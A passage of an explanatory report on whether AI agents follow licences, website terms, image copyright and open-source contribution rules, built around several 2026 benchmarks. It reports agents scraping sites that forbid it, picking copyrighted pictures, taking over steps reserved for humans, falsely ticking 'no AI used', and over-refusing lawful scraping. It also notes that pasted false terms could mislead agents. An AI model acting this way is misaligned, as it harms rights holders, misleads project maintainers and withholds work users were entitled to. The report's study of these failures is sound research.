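Xu and colleagues' tool compares each text with the closest standard licence and gives a language model the differences to interpret. It was 93.6 per cent accurate and cost about 30 per cent less in model queries than the methods they compared it with. The compatibility checker built on it found 5.2 times as many incompatible packages as existing methods, and 98 per cent of the conflicts it reported were real. If a photographer's terms closely resemble a Creative Commons licence, an agent could likewise compare the two and interpret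 the differences.

### What LiAgent detects and repairs

LiAgent, the tool from *Hidden Licensing Risks*, reads whole licences instead. One model extracts the 23 terms and labels each "can", "cannot" or "must", citing the sentences that support the label. If two sentences lead to different labels for the same term, a repair agent rereads the licence and tries to settle on one label, for up to three rounds. This step does not resolve conflicts between licences.

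LiAgent, using DeepSeek-V3 as its model, had an F1 score of 88 per cent on 124 open-source licences and 89 per cent on 16 licences written for AI models. LiDetector scored 76 and 81 per cent. The paper presents LiAgent's scores as a measure of conflict detection, but its test set contains licences with labelled terms, so they seem to measure how well LiAgent identifies the terms of individual licences.

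Detecting a conflict requires reading two licences. At 98 per cent accuracy per term, the 63 per cent chance of reading one whole licence correctly falls to 39 per cent for a pair, if errors are independent. One looser term is enough for a conflict, so a single wrong label can suggest a false conflict or hide a real one. The 52 per cent conflict rate doesn't have this problem, because the researchers based it on labels from an existing database and their own annotations.

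Changing one term at a time in the licences, for instance from "can" to "cannot", lowered LiAgent's scores by no more than two points. LiAgent could still have missed many of these changes, because the scores are averages that include the unchanged terms.

The best evidence on actual conflicts comes from developers' responses to 60 conflicts that the researchers reported to them. Developers had confirmed 11, rejected 9 and not answered the other 40 when the paper was written. All 11 confirmed conflicts involved a licence for AI models or a Creative Commons licence. None was a missing licence or a clash between MIT and Apache 2.0, although these dominate the overall count. The paper doesn't list the other 49 reports, so it's unclear whether developers rejected conflicts of those kinds or the researchers never reported any.

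Developers fixed eight of the confirmed conflicts. The researchers had chosen cases that developers could resolve by changing or clarifying a licence declaration. Other conflicts are harder to fix, because developers can't replace a model or its training data as easily as they can a software library.

An agent that finds a conflict can ask the owner for permission, but the answer may not come in time. In the study's sample, developers closed 61 per cent of licence discussions on GitHub within a day. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, half of the discussions about models were still open.

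### How licence information gets lost

Compatibility checks start from the licence attached to the copy the agent found, but licence information can disappear or change each time somebody copies a work to another site.

In 2023, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues in the Data Provenance Initiative traced more than 1,800 text datasets used to train AI back to their sources. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70 per cent of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. Hosting sites may have improved since then, but missing and conflicting licences persist. *Hidden Licensing Risks* found that 35 per cent of the repositories, models and datasets it examined declared no licence. Oderinwale and colleagues found 55 models on Hugging Face with one licence in the site's standard field and a different one in the model's own description.

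In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models into 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application, the application had a permissive licence that lacked the model's restrictions. The researchers also built a prototype rule engine with almost 200 clauses and found that it could resolve 86.4 per cent of the licence conflicts in applications.

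Some of this drift may be lawful. An application's MIT licence normally covers the application's own code, and a user who downloads the model separately still receives it under the model's licence. But an agent that reads only the application's licence file would conclude that it may use everything commercially.

Losing a restriction makes the sets of permitted licences too large. Suppose somebody reposts the BY-NC-SA photograph with a plain Attribution tag. The agent would then calculate that the blended picture may carry BY-SA and miss the conflict. A missing tag is less dangerous, since an agent that treats it as a lack of permission will look for another picture. Before relying on a generous licence, the agent should therefore trace the work to its original source and read the licence there.

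### When an owner's contract contradicts its website

A single owner's terms can also conflict, for example when the owner bans a crawler on its website but permits the same crawler in a contract. In October 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, proposed new terms for its business customers that could have put many publishers in this position.

Meta's draft terms would have let it "access, index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" websites associated with a business account, according to *Meta's scraping fight shows nobody has set the rules for AI agents* (Pachal, 2026). Meta could have trained on the material and used it to develop its products. A publisher could refuse only by giving up Meta's business tools. The terms also mentioned "test credentials", which the law professor James Grimmelmann said would let Meta sign up as a fake user to get past registration walls.

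Within a day, Meta removed the word "train" from its new business terms and limited its use of the material to advertising and business products. According to The Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), Meta said it wanted accurate information about products for sale and was not changing how it used crawlers. Publishers were not satisfied, and a Norwegian court suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies. Their trade association wanted Meta to commit to respecting reservations against scraping.

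The terms never took effect. Meta paused them indefinitely on 5 November, after a court in Brazil had also blocked them and the UK's competition authority had opened an investigation, according to *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026). Meta expects to show publishers and regulators a revised draft in early 2027 but has not set a new effective date, according to 日本時事新聞's *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026).

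The pause doesn't remove the conflict, because Meta's existing advertising terms already let it crawl advertisers' websites, including for training, as *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reports. Suppose a newspaper's marketing department accepts those terms to buy advertisements, while its technical staff ban Meta's crawlers in robots.txt. A formal language could resolve this contradiction with a fixed rule, such as AIPREF's preference for the more restrictive statement or ODRL's conflict setting. Contract law may lead to the opposite result, because an owner can always allow one company more than its public notice does. The permission given to Meta would probably prevail, unless a court or regulator found the terms unfair.

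A crawler can't discover that contract by reading only the website, but if it relies only on the contract, it may miss other people's rights. For example, the newspaper can't permit Meta to copy a freelance photographer's picture unless the photographer has authorised the newspaper to give that permission. The contract also doesn't give the consultant's agent any permission, because the newspaper made it with Meta alone.

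## Whether agents obey website terms and image licences

An agent can read a rule correctly and still break it in the middle of a task. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often that happens. In one, agents are told to scrape websites, most of which forbid it, and in the other, they have to pick a picture from a folder of free and copyrighted ones. In both, agents often broke the rules when the prompt didn't mention them, and followed them much more often when it included the terms or a reminder.

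### A request to scrape 1,895 websites

In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) asked six AI agents to scrape (automatically extract the content of) the landing pages of 1,895 popular English-language websites. Each agent had one tool, which could fetch any web address, and could use it up to five times per site. The agents could read a site's robots.txt and terms of service before deciding whether to fetch its landing page.

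The researchers classed a site as prohibiting scraping if its robots.txt or its terms forbade it. By this test, 1,626 sites prohibited scraping and 269 did not. On a site that prohibited scraping, fetching the landing page counted as a violation and not fetching it counted as compliance. On the other sites, not fetching the page counted as an over-refusal.

Each request came in eight versions. The simplest was a neutral instruction to scrape the site. Others gave links to the terms and robots.txt, pasted their text into the prompt, or warned that ignoring the rules could breach a contract or violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The eighth told the agent to ignore the terms.

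Under the neutral prompt, most of the agents complied on fewer than 5 per cent of the sites that had a prohibition. Links to the rules helped some agents much more than others. For comparison, the researchers gave the task to people.

| Who decided | Compliance with links to the rules |
|---|---|
| People | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 7.9% |
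| Qwen3 Max | 7.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.7% |

Claude's compliance reached 83.6 per cent when the prompt contained the terms. Imperial and colleagues report that it rose "by 85%" between the neutral prompt and the legal warning. They presumably mean percentage points, in which case Claude complied on at least 85 per cent of sites with a prohibition after the warning.

Imperial and colleagues expect compliance in everyday use to be closer to the results for the neutral prompt, because few users will paste a website's terms into a request. They suggest that model providers might have to put similar instructions in the system prompt, which a model receives before the user's request. The agents also relied on the pasted text without checking it against the live site, so someone could paste in false terms that allow everything.

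### Agents fetched the terms and scraped anyway

Most of the agents looked at the rules when they had links to them. GPT-5.2 fetched robots.txt every time and the linked terms 82.8 per cent of the time, but it complied on only 14.2 per cent of the sites that had prohibitions.

To find out why, the researchers sampled 1,260 violations, 30 for each agent under each of seven prompts. The agent had given a reason in 535 of them, and another language model sorted these reasons into categories. In 69.7 per cent of the 535, the agent had found no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5 per cent, it had misread the terms as allowing scraping. The agent gave the reason that the terms were not legally binding in only 0.9 per cent.

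Imperial and colleagues conclude that most violations happen because agents misinterpret legal terms, not because they ignore or reject them. That explanation fits the 18.5 per cent better than the 69.7 per cent, where agents relied on robots.txt alone and so made a mistake about which document to consult. The evidence is also incomplete, because agents gave no reason for more than half of the violations and may not have reported the real cause of the rest.

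Relying on robots.txt is a mistake because most site owners who forbid scraping do so only in prose. The researchers published both labels for a random sample of 100 sites, including 20 news and media sites and 20 shops.

| What forbids scraping | All 1,895 sites | 20 news and media sites | 20 shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the terms of service | 1,024 | 3 | 15 |
| robots.txt, with or without the terms | 602 | 17 | 2 |
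| Neither | 269 | 0 | 3 |

A program that read only robots.txt would miss the ban on 1,024 of the 1,626 sites that prohibit scraping, or 63 per cent. Of the 1,293 sites with no ban in robots.txt, 79 per cent forbid scraping in their terms. The absence of a ban in robots.txt is therefore weak evidence that an agent has permission to scrape a site, especially a shop's.

Site owners could reduce the problem by repeating the ban in robots.txt, but some of their rules will have to stay in prose as long as they can't use that file to set rules for agents as a group.

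### Classifying terms is easier than acting on them

When GPT-5.2 classified the websites' terms, its labels agreed with human labels 97.9 per cent of the time. The same model complied on only 14.2 per cent of sites with prohibitions when it worked as an agent with links to the rules. High scores on reading tests therefore don't show that an agent will apply what it reads.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, though, because the classifier had an easier job. Its prompt contained the terms, a list of words to look for, detailed instructions for unclear cases and a rule that a ban on copying counts as a ban on scraping. The agents received no such guidance, and their tool cut off every page after 8,000 characters, so they never saw a ban that came later.

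Some of the links also led to the wrong page. The paper prints four records of Claude following links, and none of the four links returned the site's general terms of use. Microsoft's link went to a page about recycling rules, and the US National Institutes of Health's went to one about congressional hearings. Adobe's led to the terms for its stock-photo service, and the link for the car rental company Budget redirected to a privacy notice. If such links are common in the full set, an agent that "fetched the terms" may never have seen them.

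In the Microsoft case, Claude noticed the mistake and reported that it could not verify the real terms, but scraped the page anyway. With Budget, it found the right page but could not read it, because the text loaded only through JavaScript, code that runs in the browser. It then declined to scrape the site, which the benchmark counted as an over-refusal. An agent needs a consistent policy for missing terms, which Claude lacked in these two cases.

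### Why one score is not enough

It would be simpler to rank agents by the share of sites on which they behaved correctly, but that score can be badly misleading. Because 1,626 of the 1,895 sites prohibit scraping, an agent that refused every request would be right on 85.8 per cent of them. Claude with the terms pasted in was right on about 84.8 per cent:

(0.836 × 1,626 + 0.918 × 269) ÷ 1,895 ≈ 0.848

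The 0.918 is the share of permitted sites that Claude scraped, since its over-refusal rate was 8.2 per cent. The combined score therefore ranks a useless agent slightly above one that can tell most permitted sites from prohibited ones.

The compliance rate minus the over-refusal rate better measures whether an agent can distinguish the two kinds of site. An agent that refuses at random scores about zero, however often it refuses.

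| Who decided | Compliance | Over-refusal | Difference in points | Correct on all sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that always refuses | 100% | 100% | 0 | 85.8% |
| Agent that never refuses | 0% | 0% | 0 | 14.2% |
| Claude, terms pasted in | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 | 84.8% |
| People, neutral prompt | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 | 50.6% |
| People, legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 | 63.6% |

The last column gives the score each agent would get on the benchmark's mix of sites. This score changes with the mix, even if the agent's behaviour doesn't. If only 14.2 per cent of sites prohibited scraping, the agent that always refuses would be right on 14.2 per cent of sites and Claude on 90.6 per cent. Compliance and over-refusal rates don't depend on the mix, but researchers need to report both for the same prompt.

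In their abstract, Imperial and colleagues report low compliance for most agents when asked to scrape and, as a contrast, an over-refusal rate of 98.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The 98.5 per cent comes from the prompt that told the agent to ignore the terms, but they leave out the prompt, so a reader could easily conclude that Claude nearly always refuses lawful requests. An earlier abstract by Imperial and colleagues gave 98.8 per cent and also left out the prompt.

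Claude evidently treated the instruction to ignore the terms as suspicious and refused even when a site had no ban. This matters because people say such things casually. A consultant who wrote "forget the terms, just get me the page" would have been refused on about 265 of the 269 sites without a ban.

### People were more cautious, but not much better at telling sites apart

The human baseline used three of the prompts (the neutral one, the one with links, and the one with the legal warning) and had 180 participants in the United States. Each combination of prompt and site type was shown to a separate group of 30 people, and each person decided whether to scrape each of 15 websites. Pressing the "scrape" button only displayed a saved copy of the page.

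Under the neutral prompt, people's compliance was 48.9 per cent, against less than 5 per cent for most agents, though Imperial and colleagues describe the two as comparable. People were mostly being cautious in general, because they also refused on 38.9 per cent of the sites without a ban. They had no links to the rules under that prompt, so they could do little more than guess.

The screen may have encouraged this caution by showing "Do not scrape" as a button beside "Scrape this site", which made refusing look like a normal answer. The agents, by contrast, were told to scrape and given a tool for it, so they had to think of refusing on their own.

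When people had links, they opened the terms of sites that prohibited scraping 38.9 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 83 per cent for the agents. People who read the terms complied by not scraping 67.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.7 per cent for those who didn't. Some of that difference may arise because careful people are more likely both to read the terms and to refuse to scrape.

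### What ScrapeBench counts as scraping

ScrapeBench counts a single visit to a landing page as a violation. It kept the number of visits low to avoid burdening the sites, but many bans on scraping are aimed at people who copy whole catalogues or archives. An agent that opens one page for one user is doing something close to ordinary browsing. Some terms forbid any automated access, and the benchmark's rule is reasonable for those.

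The labels for the terms are also broad. A ban on copying or republishing content counts as a ban on scraping, so an ordinary copyright clause can put a site in the prohibited group. That probably helps explain why 86 per cent of the sites are in it. An agent could reasonably conclude that such a clause forbids republishing the page but not opening it, and the benchmark would still record a violation if the agent opened the page.

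The robots.txt labels have a different problem. A site counts as prohibiting scraping if it bans all visitors or blocks an AI agent by name, such as ClaudeBot. But the researchers' tool identified itself as AcademicResearchBot. If a site bans only ClaudeBot, the robots.txt standard allows AcademicResearchBot to visit, yet an agent that understood this and visited would again be counted as violating the ban. Many of the 602 bans may name only particular agents, because banning every visitor would also shut out search engines.

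Both problems make the agents' compliance look worse than it was, but they are unlikely to explain rates below 5 per cent. Claude's rate of 83.6 per cent with the terms pasted in suggests that most of the bans were clear enough for a model to recognise. Imperial and colleagues don't claim that any visit broke the law. Whether one did depends on questions of contract and computer access that the benchmark leaves out.

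GPT-5.2 also fetched 409 of the sites through third-party reader services, which download a page and pass on its text. Most of these sites had not blocked GPT-5.2 first. The benchmark treats this like a direct visit, but the website's owner sees a request from the reader service and can't tell that it was made for an agent.

Three of the agents may have been tested less than the others. A full run tests each of 1,895 sites with eight prompts, for a total of 15,160 trials, and each trial needs at least one request to the model. The paper's cost records list only 3,464 requests for Kimi, 5,340 for Grok and 13,934 for Qwen. Either these models did not complete the full benchmark or the records are incomplete.

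### Choosing a picture from a mixed folder

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested agents on a task much like the consultant's: choosing the cover image for a slide deck that a hiking company would show to investors. In two other tasks, agents chose a banner for the company's website and a picture to print on T-shirts and caps.

The folder held 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 copyrighted ones from the stock library DepositPhotos. The researchers matched them in pairs with similar subjects and visual quality, and removed any with visible watermarks. The agent was supposed to find out which pictures were free to use by reading the metadata, where a copyright notice named either DepositPhotos or the public domain. Every task had a lawful solution, since suitable public-domain pictures were always available.

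The 11 models each did every task 240 times under each of four prompts. One prompt was neutral, one asked for a picture that the user could use under US copyright law, and one said the job was urgent. The fourth also said the job was urgent, and told the agent not to worry about whether the user had the right to use the picture. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent chose a copyrighted picture for the slide deck.

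| Who chose | Neutral | Reminder of copyright | Urgent | "Don't worry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40.0% | 0.0% | 35.7% | 46.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.8% | 10.4% | 40.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.2% | 10.4% | 42.1% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.0% | 13.8% | 43.3% | 25.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.4% | 19.2% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.4% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 66.7% |

These figures are worse than they look. Half the pictures were copyrighted, so an agent that paid no attention to copyright would choose one about 50 per cent of the time. Llama 4 Scout's result under the neutral prompt was no better than that. Suppose an agent either checks the notice and obeys it or chooses blindly. If c is the share of runs in which it checks and obeys, the violation rate is:

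(1 − c) × 50%

Claude's violation rate of 38.8 per cent would then mean that it checked and obeyed in only 22 per cent of runs. With the reminder, it would have done so in 79 per cent. Real agents don't fall neatly into these two groups, but the calculation shows that an agent can rarely check and still have a violation rate below 40 per cent.

The one-sentence reminder helped every model. Urgency alone made little difference. All seven proprietary models chose fewer copyrighted pictures under the "don't worry" prompt than under the neutral one, while all four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, chose more.

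Hui and colleagues suggest that even a dismissive mention of copyright may lead the proprietary models to consider it. Claude's refusals in ScrapeBench fit this explanation. In both tests, telling a model to ignore a rule sometimes made it more cautious than not mentioning the rule. The extra caution was useful in Copyright-Bench, where a free picture was always available, but harmful on websites that had no ban.

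The 176 human participants did about as badly as the best agents under the neutral prompt and better with the reminder. Across all three tasks, about one person in 45 chose a copyrighted picture after the reminder. That suggests people respond to a reminder more reliably than agents do, but with only about 15 people for each combination of task and prompt, the sample is too small to show by how much.

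### Why agents chose copyrighted pictures

The researchers read the records of 100 violations by GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Qwen-3VL. In about 45 per cent, the agent never opened the metadata. It looked at the picture, judged that it suited the task and submitted it. Better reading would not help in these cases, because the agent did not look for the terms.

In about 25 per cent, the agent read the metadata but used the picture anyway. Sometimes it assumed that the user had already obtained the rights because the picture was in the project's folder. At other times it correctly identified a picture as copyrighted, but after inspecting many more it lost track of which ones it had ruled out. In about another 10 per cent, the agent noted the legal risk but put the user's instruction first. The remaining 20 per cent were mixed and included cases where the agent described a file that did not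 exist.

An agent that forgets which pictures it has ruled out could list each picture's licence status and choose only from those marked as free. The test makes this problem more likely, because every prompt required the agent to inspect all 200 pictures before deciding. The consultant's agent would normally consider far fewer.

The assumption about the folder is more defensible than the scoring implies. Businesses buy pictures from stock libraries, and the DepositPhotos notice, which identifies the owner, could appear on a picture whether or not the company had paid for it. An employee who found both kinds of picture in a project folder might well assume that a colleague had bought the stock ones. The best response would be to ask or to pick a public-domain picture, but the only final action available to the agent was to submit a picture.

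### Two oddities in the Copyright-Bench results

Hui and colleagues repeated the test after removing the copyright notices from the metadata. The reminder still cut GPT-5.2's violation rate for the slide deck from 42.2 to 15.2 per cent, almost the same as when the notices were there. The pictures were visually matched, so the model must have had another clue about which ones it could use, unless it declined to choose. The clue may have been the file names. In one violation, an agent invented a file called "nps_150.jpg", and NPS is the National Park Service's abbreviation, so some real names may have revealed the source.

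Another clue would also help explain why Llama 4 Scout chose copyrighted pictures 66.7 per cent of the time under the "don't worry" prompt. A model that ignored copyright would choose them 50 per cent of the time, so something else about the stock pictures or their files must have led Scout to choose them more often.

Under the neutral prompt, each of the 11 models had almost the same number of violations on all three tasks, with counts differing by at most two runs out of 240. Counts from independent runs would normally differ by about a dozen, even if the task had no effect. The runs may not have been independent, so the exact percentages need replication. The benefit of the reminder is probably real, since it is large and appears in every model.

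Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, give another reason not to rely on notices alone. They tested models that process images and text on 50,000 examples, each pairing content with a query that could lead to infringement. Even leading proprietary models often failed to recognise or respect copyrighted content, including when a copyright notice accompanied it. Adding a tool for checking copyright reduced the risk of infringement in every setting tested.

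### Conditional terms are missing from both tests

Neither benchmark covers cases like the photograph in the consultant's deck, which is free for some uses and forbidden for others. Imperial and colleagues excluded websites that allow scraping only under conditions such as noncommercial use or giving credit. Hui and colleagues used only pictures that were in the public domain or had all rights reserved. Both teams did this so that each test case would have a clear right answer, a sensible choice for a first test.

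Conditional terms would probably be harder for agents to follow, because the right answer depends on what the deck is for. A binary test also can't detect when an agent uses a permitted photograph without crediting it. These benchmarks are therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how well the same agents would handle Creative Commons licences, except where ScrapeBench's broad labels count against the agents.

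Copyright-Bench used models released up to December 2025, and ScrapeBench used models available in February 2026. Newer models have since replaced them and may behave differently. Small changes in training or in the system prompt could have a large effect, as one sentence in the user's request did.

### What deployed products do

In ScrapeBench, the researchers supplied the fetching tool, so the model decided whether to look at robots.txt. In commercial products, the provider's software fetches the pages and can check the file even if the model doesn't. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested this software between September and November 2026 by asking AI services about pages on websites that the researchers controlled.

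Only Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt, doing so within the hour before 99.9 per cent of its page requests. OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers never requested it. OpenAI says robots.txt "may not apply" because a person starts these visits, while Anthropic makes no such exception. In early 2025, Kim and colleagues recorded the same OpenAI fetcher, ChatGPT-User, obeying a total ban in robots.txt, so its behaviour appears to have changed.

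The test sites allowed every visitor, so Chen and colleagues measured whether the fetchers checked the file, not whether they would have obeyed a ban. But a fetcher that never checks the file can't respond to a ban in it. xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests per question and presented itself as an ordinary browser, so a site owner could not have recognised it by name.

Even a fetcher that obeyed robots.txt perfectly would visit the 1,024 ScrapeBench sites whose only ban on scraping is in their terms. The model has to read those terms itself, but none of the services could read text that loads only through JavaScript, as Budget's terms did. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also reused stored copies of pages for anywhere from half an hour to more than a day, so an agent could follow terms that the site's owner had already replaced.

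Field reports show that agents also break usage rules outside benchmarks, but not how often. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents used aggressive methods to collect public data from government sites, sometimes against explicit usage policies.

LARA, a test from Aithos, provides some evidence on a later model, though it concerns other laws, such as the EU's AI Act. It puts agents in simulated jobs where they can reach their goal only by breaking the law. Claude Opus 4.7 did best and still broke the law 46 per cent of the time. The first version had only 10 scenarios, and by design an agent that always finishes its task fails all of them. In Copyright-Bench, by contrast, the agent can finish the job lawfully. The consultant's request for a picture resembles Copyright-Bench, since another picture will do. It would be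 closer to LARA if the pitch depended on figures that appear only in one particular chart.

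## Whether coding agents obey the rules of a repository

Software projects also set terms for contributors. Suppose the consultant's agent finds a bug in the charting program, and the consultant asks it to fix the bug and submit the fix to the project. The GPL lets anyone change the program, but the project decides which changes to accept. It may require contributors to run certain tests or disclose their use of AI, or it may ban AI contributions.

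### Where projects put their rules

A project keeps its code in a repository, usually on a site such as GitHub. Contributors save their changes as commits, each with a short message, and offer them to the project in a pull request. The rules for commits and pull requests can be in several places.

| Place | Usual content | When an agent sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence file | Terms for using and passing on the code | If it opens the file |
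| Contributing guide | Rules on style, tests and commits | If it opens the file or follows a link |
| Pull request template | Questions and checkboxes for contributors | If it looks for the template or opens a pull request on the website |
| Agent instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Commands, conventions and limits for agents | At the start, if its software loads that file |

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of llama.cpp, a program for running language models. Its AGENTS.md contains rules on refusing work and leaving steps to a human, but the rules on disclosing AI use and testing changes are in the contributing guide and the template, where an agent may never look.

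Many projects have no agent instruction file. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active repositories and found that 26.3 per cent had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level.

An agent can't make up for a missing rules file by following good general practice, because projects' rules contradict one another. Django requires an issue number in commit messages and Flask prohibits one (Truong, Goh and colleagues, 2026, *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*). Projects also disagree about crediting AI. In Zarzycki's census, 7.4 per cent of the instruction files with rules on commit messages prohibited crediting AI and 3.5 per cent required it. For pull requests, more files required disclosure (5.7 per cent) than prohibited it (1.9 per cent). A language model classified the rules, so these shares are approximate.

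### Four kinds of rule about AI contributions

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, from 106 resolved issues (mostly bug reports) in 49 repositories with written AI policies. Each agent received the repository as it was before the fix and had to resolve the issue and prepare a pull request. Each task tested one kind of rule:

- **Refuse:** the project bans AI contributions, so the agent has to decline and give that reason.
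- **Disclose:** the agent has to say truthfully which AI did the work.
- **Verify:** the agent has to run certain checks.
- **Hand off:** the agent has to leave a step, such as opening the pull request, to a human.

The unaided agents worked in the unchanged repository. In the reminder condition, the researchers added a sentence to AGENTS.md saying that AI-assisted contributions must follow the project's AI policy. In the quotation condition, they added the rule itself. In the feedback condition, they sent one message to each agent that had broken the rule unaided, naming the clause and asking the agent to fix its submission.

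Unaided agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in 12 of 347 runs (3.5 per cent), excluding tasks in which their software loaded the rule automatically. The table shows how many valid runs complied. In the feedback rows, the first number is how many runs the agent corrected after receiving the message, and the second is how many runs received it.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
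|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Unaided | 7/30 | 5/30 | 12/30 | 11/30 |
| | Reminder | 4/29 | 9/29 | 18/30 | 11/30 |
| | Quotation | 6/30 | 18/30 | 23/30 | 23/30 |
| | Feedback | 17/23 | 11/25 | 18/19 | 18/19 |
| Verify | Unaided | 14/26 | 1/25 | 23/25 | 11/26 |
| | Reminder | 12/25 | 2/25 | 21/25 | 12/26 |
| | Quotation | 12/26 | 2/26 | 23/25 | 11/26 |
| | Feedback | 13/14 | 27/27 | 2/2 | 16/19 |
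| Refuse | Unaided | 0/29 | 0/29 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| | Reminder | 0/28 | 0/29 | 1/30 | 0/30 |
| | Quotation | 0/27 | 0/29 | 3/30 | 0/30 |
| | Feedback | 4/27 | 2/30 | 0/30 | 7/30 |
| Hand off | Unaided | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/10 |
| | Feedback | 3/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/10 |

Quoting the rule helped three of the four agents disclose their use of AI, and feedback fixed most of the remaining cases. GPT-5.3-Codex improved least because it often named the wrong company. Like DeepSeek, it sometimes signed its work as Claude. The agent's software has access to the name of the model it is running, so it could add the correct name itself. In other runs, an agent ticked a box stating that no AI had been used.

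The reminder and the quotation made almost no difference to verification, but feedback fixed 58 of 62 omissions. According to the paper's abstract, all three kinds of help were effective, but the table doesn't support that for verification. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 23 of 25 unaided runs, probably because it tests its work by default.

The table shows a few refusals of banned work, although according to the abstract, agents never refused it under any condition. GPT-5.5 refused once with the reminder and three times with the quotation, and the other three agents withdrew 13 contributions after feedback. That is only 4 refusals in 233 runs with a reminder or quotation, and 13 withdrawals in 117 runs with feedback.

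Each cell has only about 30 runs, so the individual rates are rough. For 0 out of 30, the exact 95 per cent interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) is 0 to 11.6 per cent. It is about 2 to 27 per cent for GPT-5.5's 3 out of 30, and 10 to 42 per cent for Claude's 7 out of 30. Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more resistant to withdrawing contributions, because GPT-5.5 withdrew none and GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew two. That difference could easily be due to chance, and GPT-5.5 was also the only agent that refused without feedback.

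The handoff results are weaker still, since 0 out of 9 is consistent with a true rate of up to 33.6 per cent. In 19 of the 106 tasks, the agent's software loaded the rule automatically, so the researchers ran those tasks without the reminder or quotation. Judging by the numbers of runs, nearly all the handoff tasks were among these 19. If so, the agents took over the human's step even though the rule had already been loaded.

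### 823 written rules turned into checkers

AI policies are a small part of what a project expects from contributors. Truong and colleagues used SWE-CC, a benchmark based on the documentation of 12 Python projects, to test whether coding agents follow the other rules. Claude Opus 5 extracted 1,759 rules, and the researchers kept the 823 mandatory ones that a program could check. Claude then wrote a checker for each, much as the translation pipelines do for access rules.

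A checker first selects the cases a rule applies to and then tests them. For example, the SymPy project limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, so the checker selects every commit the agent made and measures the first line of its message. If the agent made no commits, the rule counts neither for nor against the agent.

Two software engineers reviewed 150 checkers and accepted an average of 87.2 per cent, weighted for project size (95 per cent interval 82.1 to 92.3). Most of their disagreements concerned checkers that covered more cases than the rule does. The researchers did not correct any checkers after the review, so roughly one in eight is probably faulty.

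Another 529 checkers are approximate by design. Django's commit messages should be in the past tense, for instance, and the checker for this rule looks for a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. It matched a human reading in 99.6 per cent of 3,661 commits. Using only the 294 exact checkers changes the agents' compliance rates by at most 4.7 points, so the approximations don't explain the main result.

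Four models each worked on 500 bug-fixing tasks in two agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, under two settings, for a total of 8,000 runs. In one setting, the prompt gave the web address of the project's guidelines and told the agent to read them first. In the other, the prompt pointed to a local file that listed the project's rules.

| | Web address | List of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent tried to open the rules | 28.9% | 91.6% |
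| Applicable rules that agents broke | 43.1% | 34.3% |
| Tasks with a working fix | 82.8% | 82.3% |

Agents with only the web address retrieved text from the guidelines in only 12.6 per cent of runs. Some attempts failed because the agent's software cut off long pages or the agent mishandled unusual characters. Their compliance rate of about 57 per cent therefore mostly measures how well their habits happened to match the project's rules. Nearly every agent opened the list, but it raised compliance by less than nine points.

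How much the list helped depended on the type of rule. The table gives average compliance rates for the four models in OpenHands.

| Type of rule | Web address | List of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull requests and release notes | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Code quality | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
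| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Specialised changes | 72.8% | 69.3% |

Models already write Python in the usual style, so the list added little there. Commit rules vary between projects, so an agent has to read them to follow them. The figures for code quality are uncertain because the checkers could decide only about 27 per cent of the cases where a rule applied. The other cases often needed evidence that the researchers had not stored, such as the results of a full test run.

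The score for AI-assisted contributions makes agents look worse than they are. Eighteen of the 823 rules, most of them in this category, need a person to do something, such as certify that they have read and understood the change, so an agent working alone can't satisfy them. But agents also left out disclosures they could have made. In Yang and colleagues' quotation condition, three of the four agents disclosed in at least 60 per cent of runs. The difference may arise because a single quoted rule is easier to notice than one among the 78 on Django's list.

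### Rules that agents receive automatically

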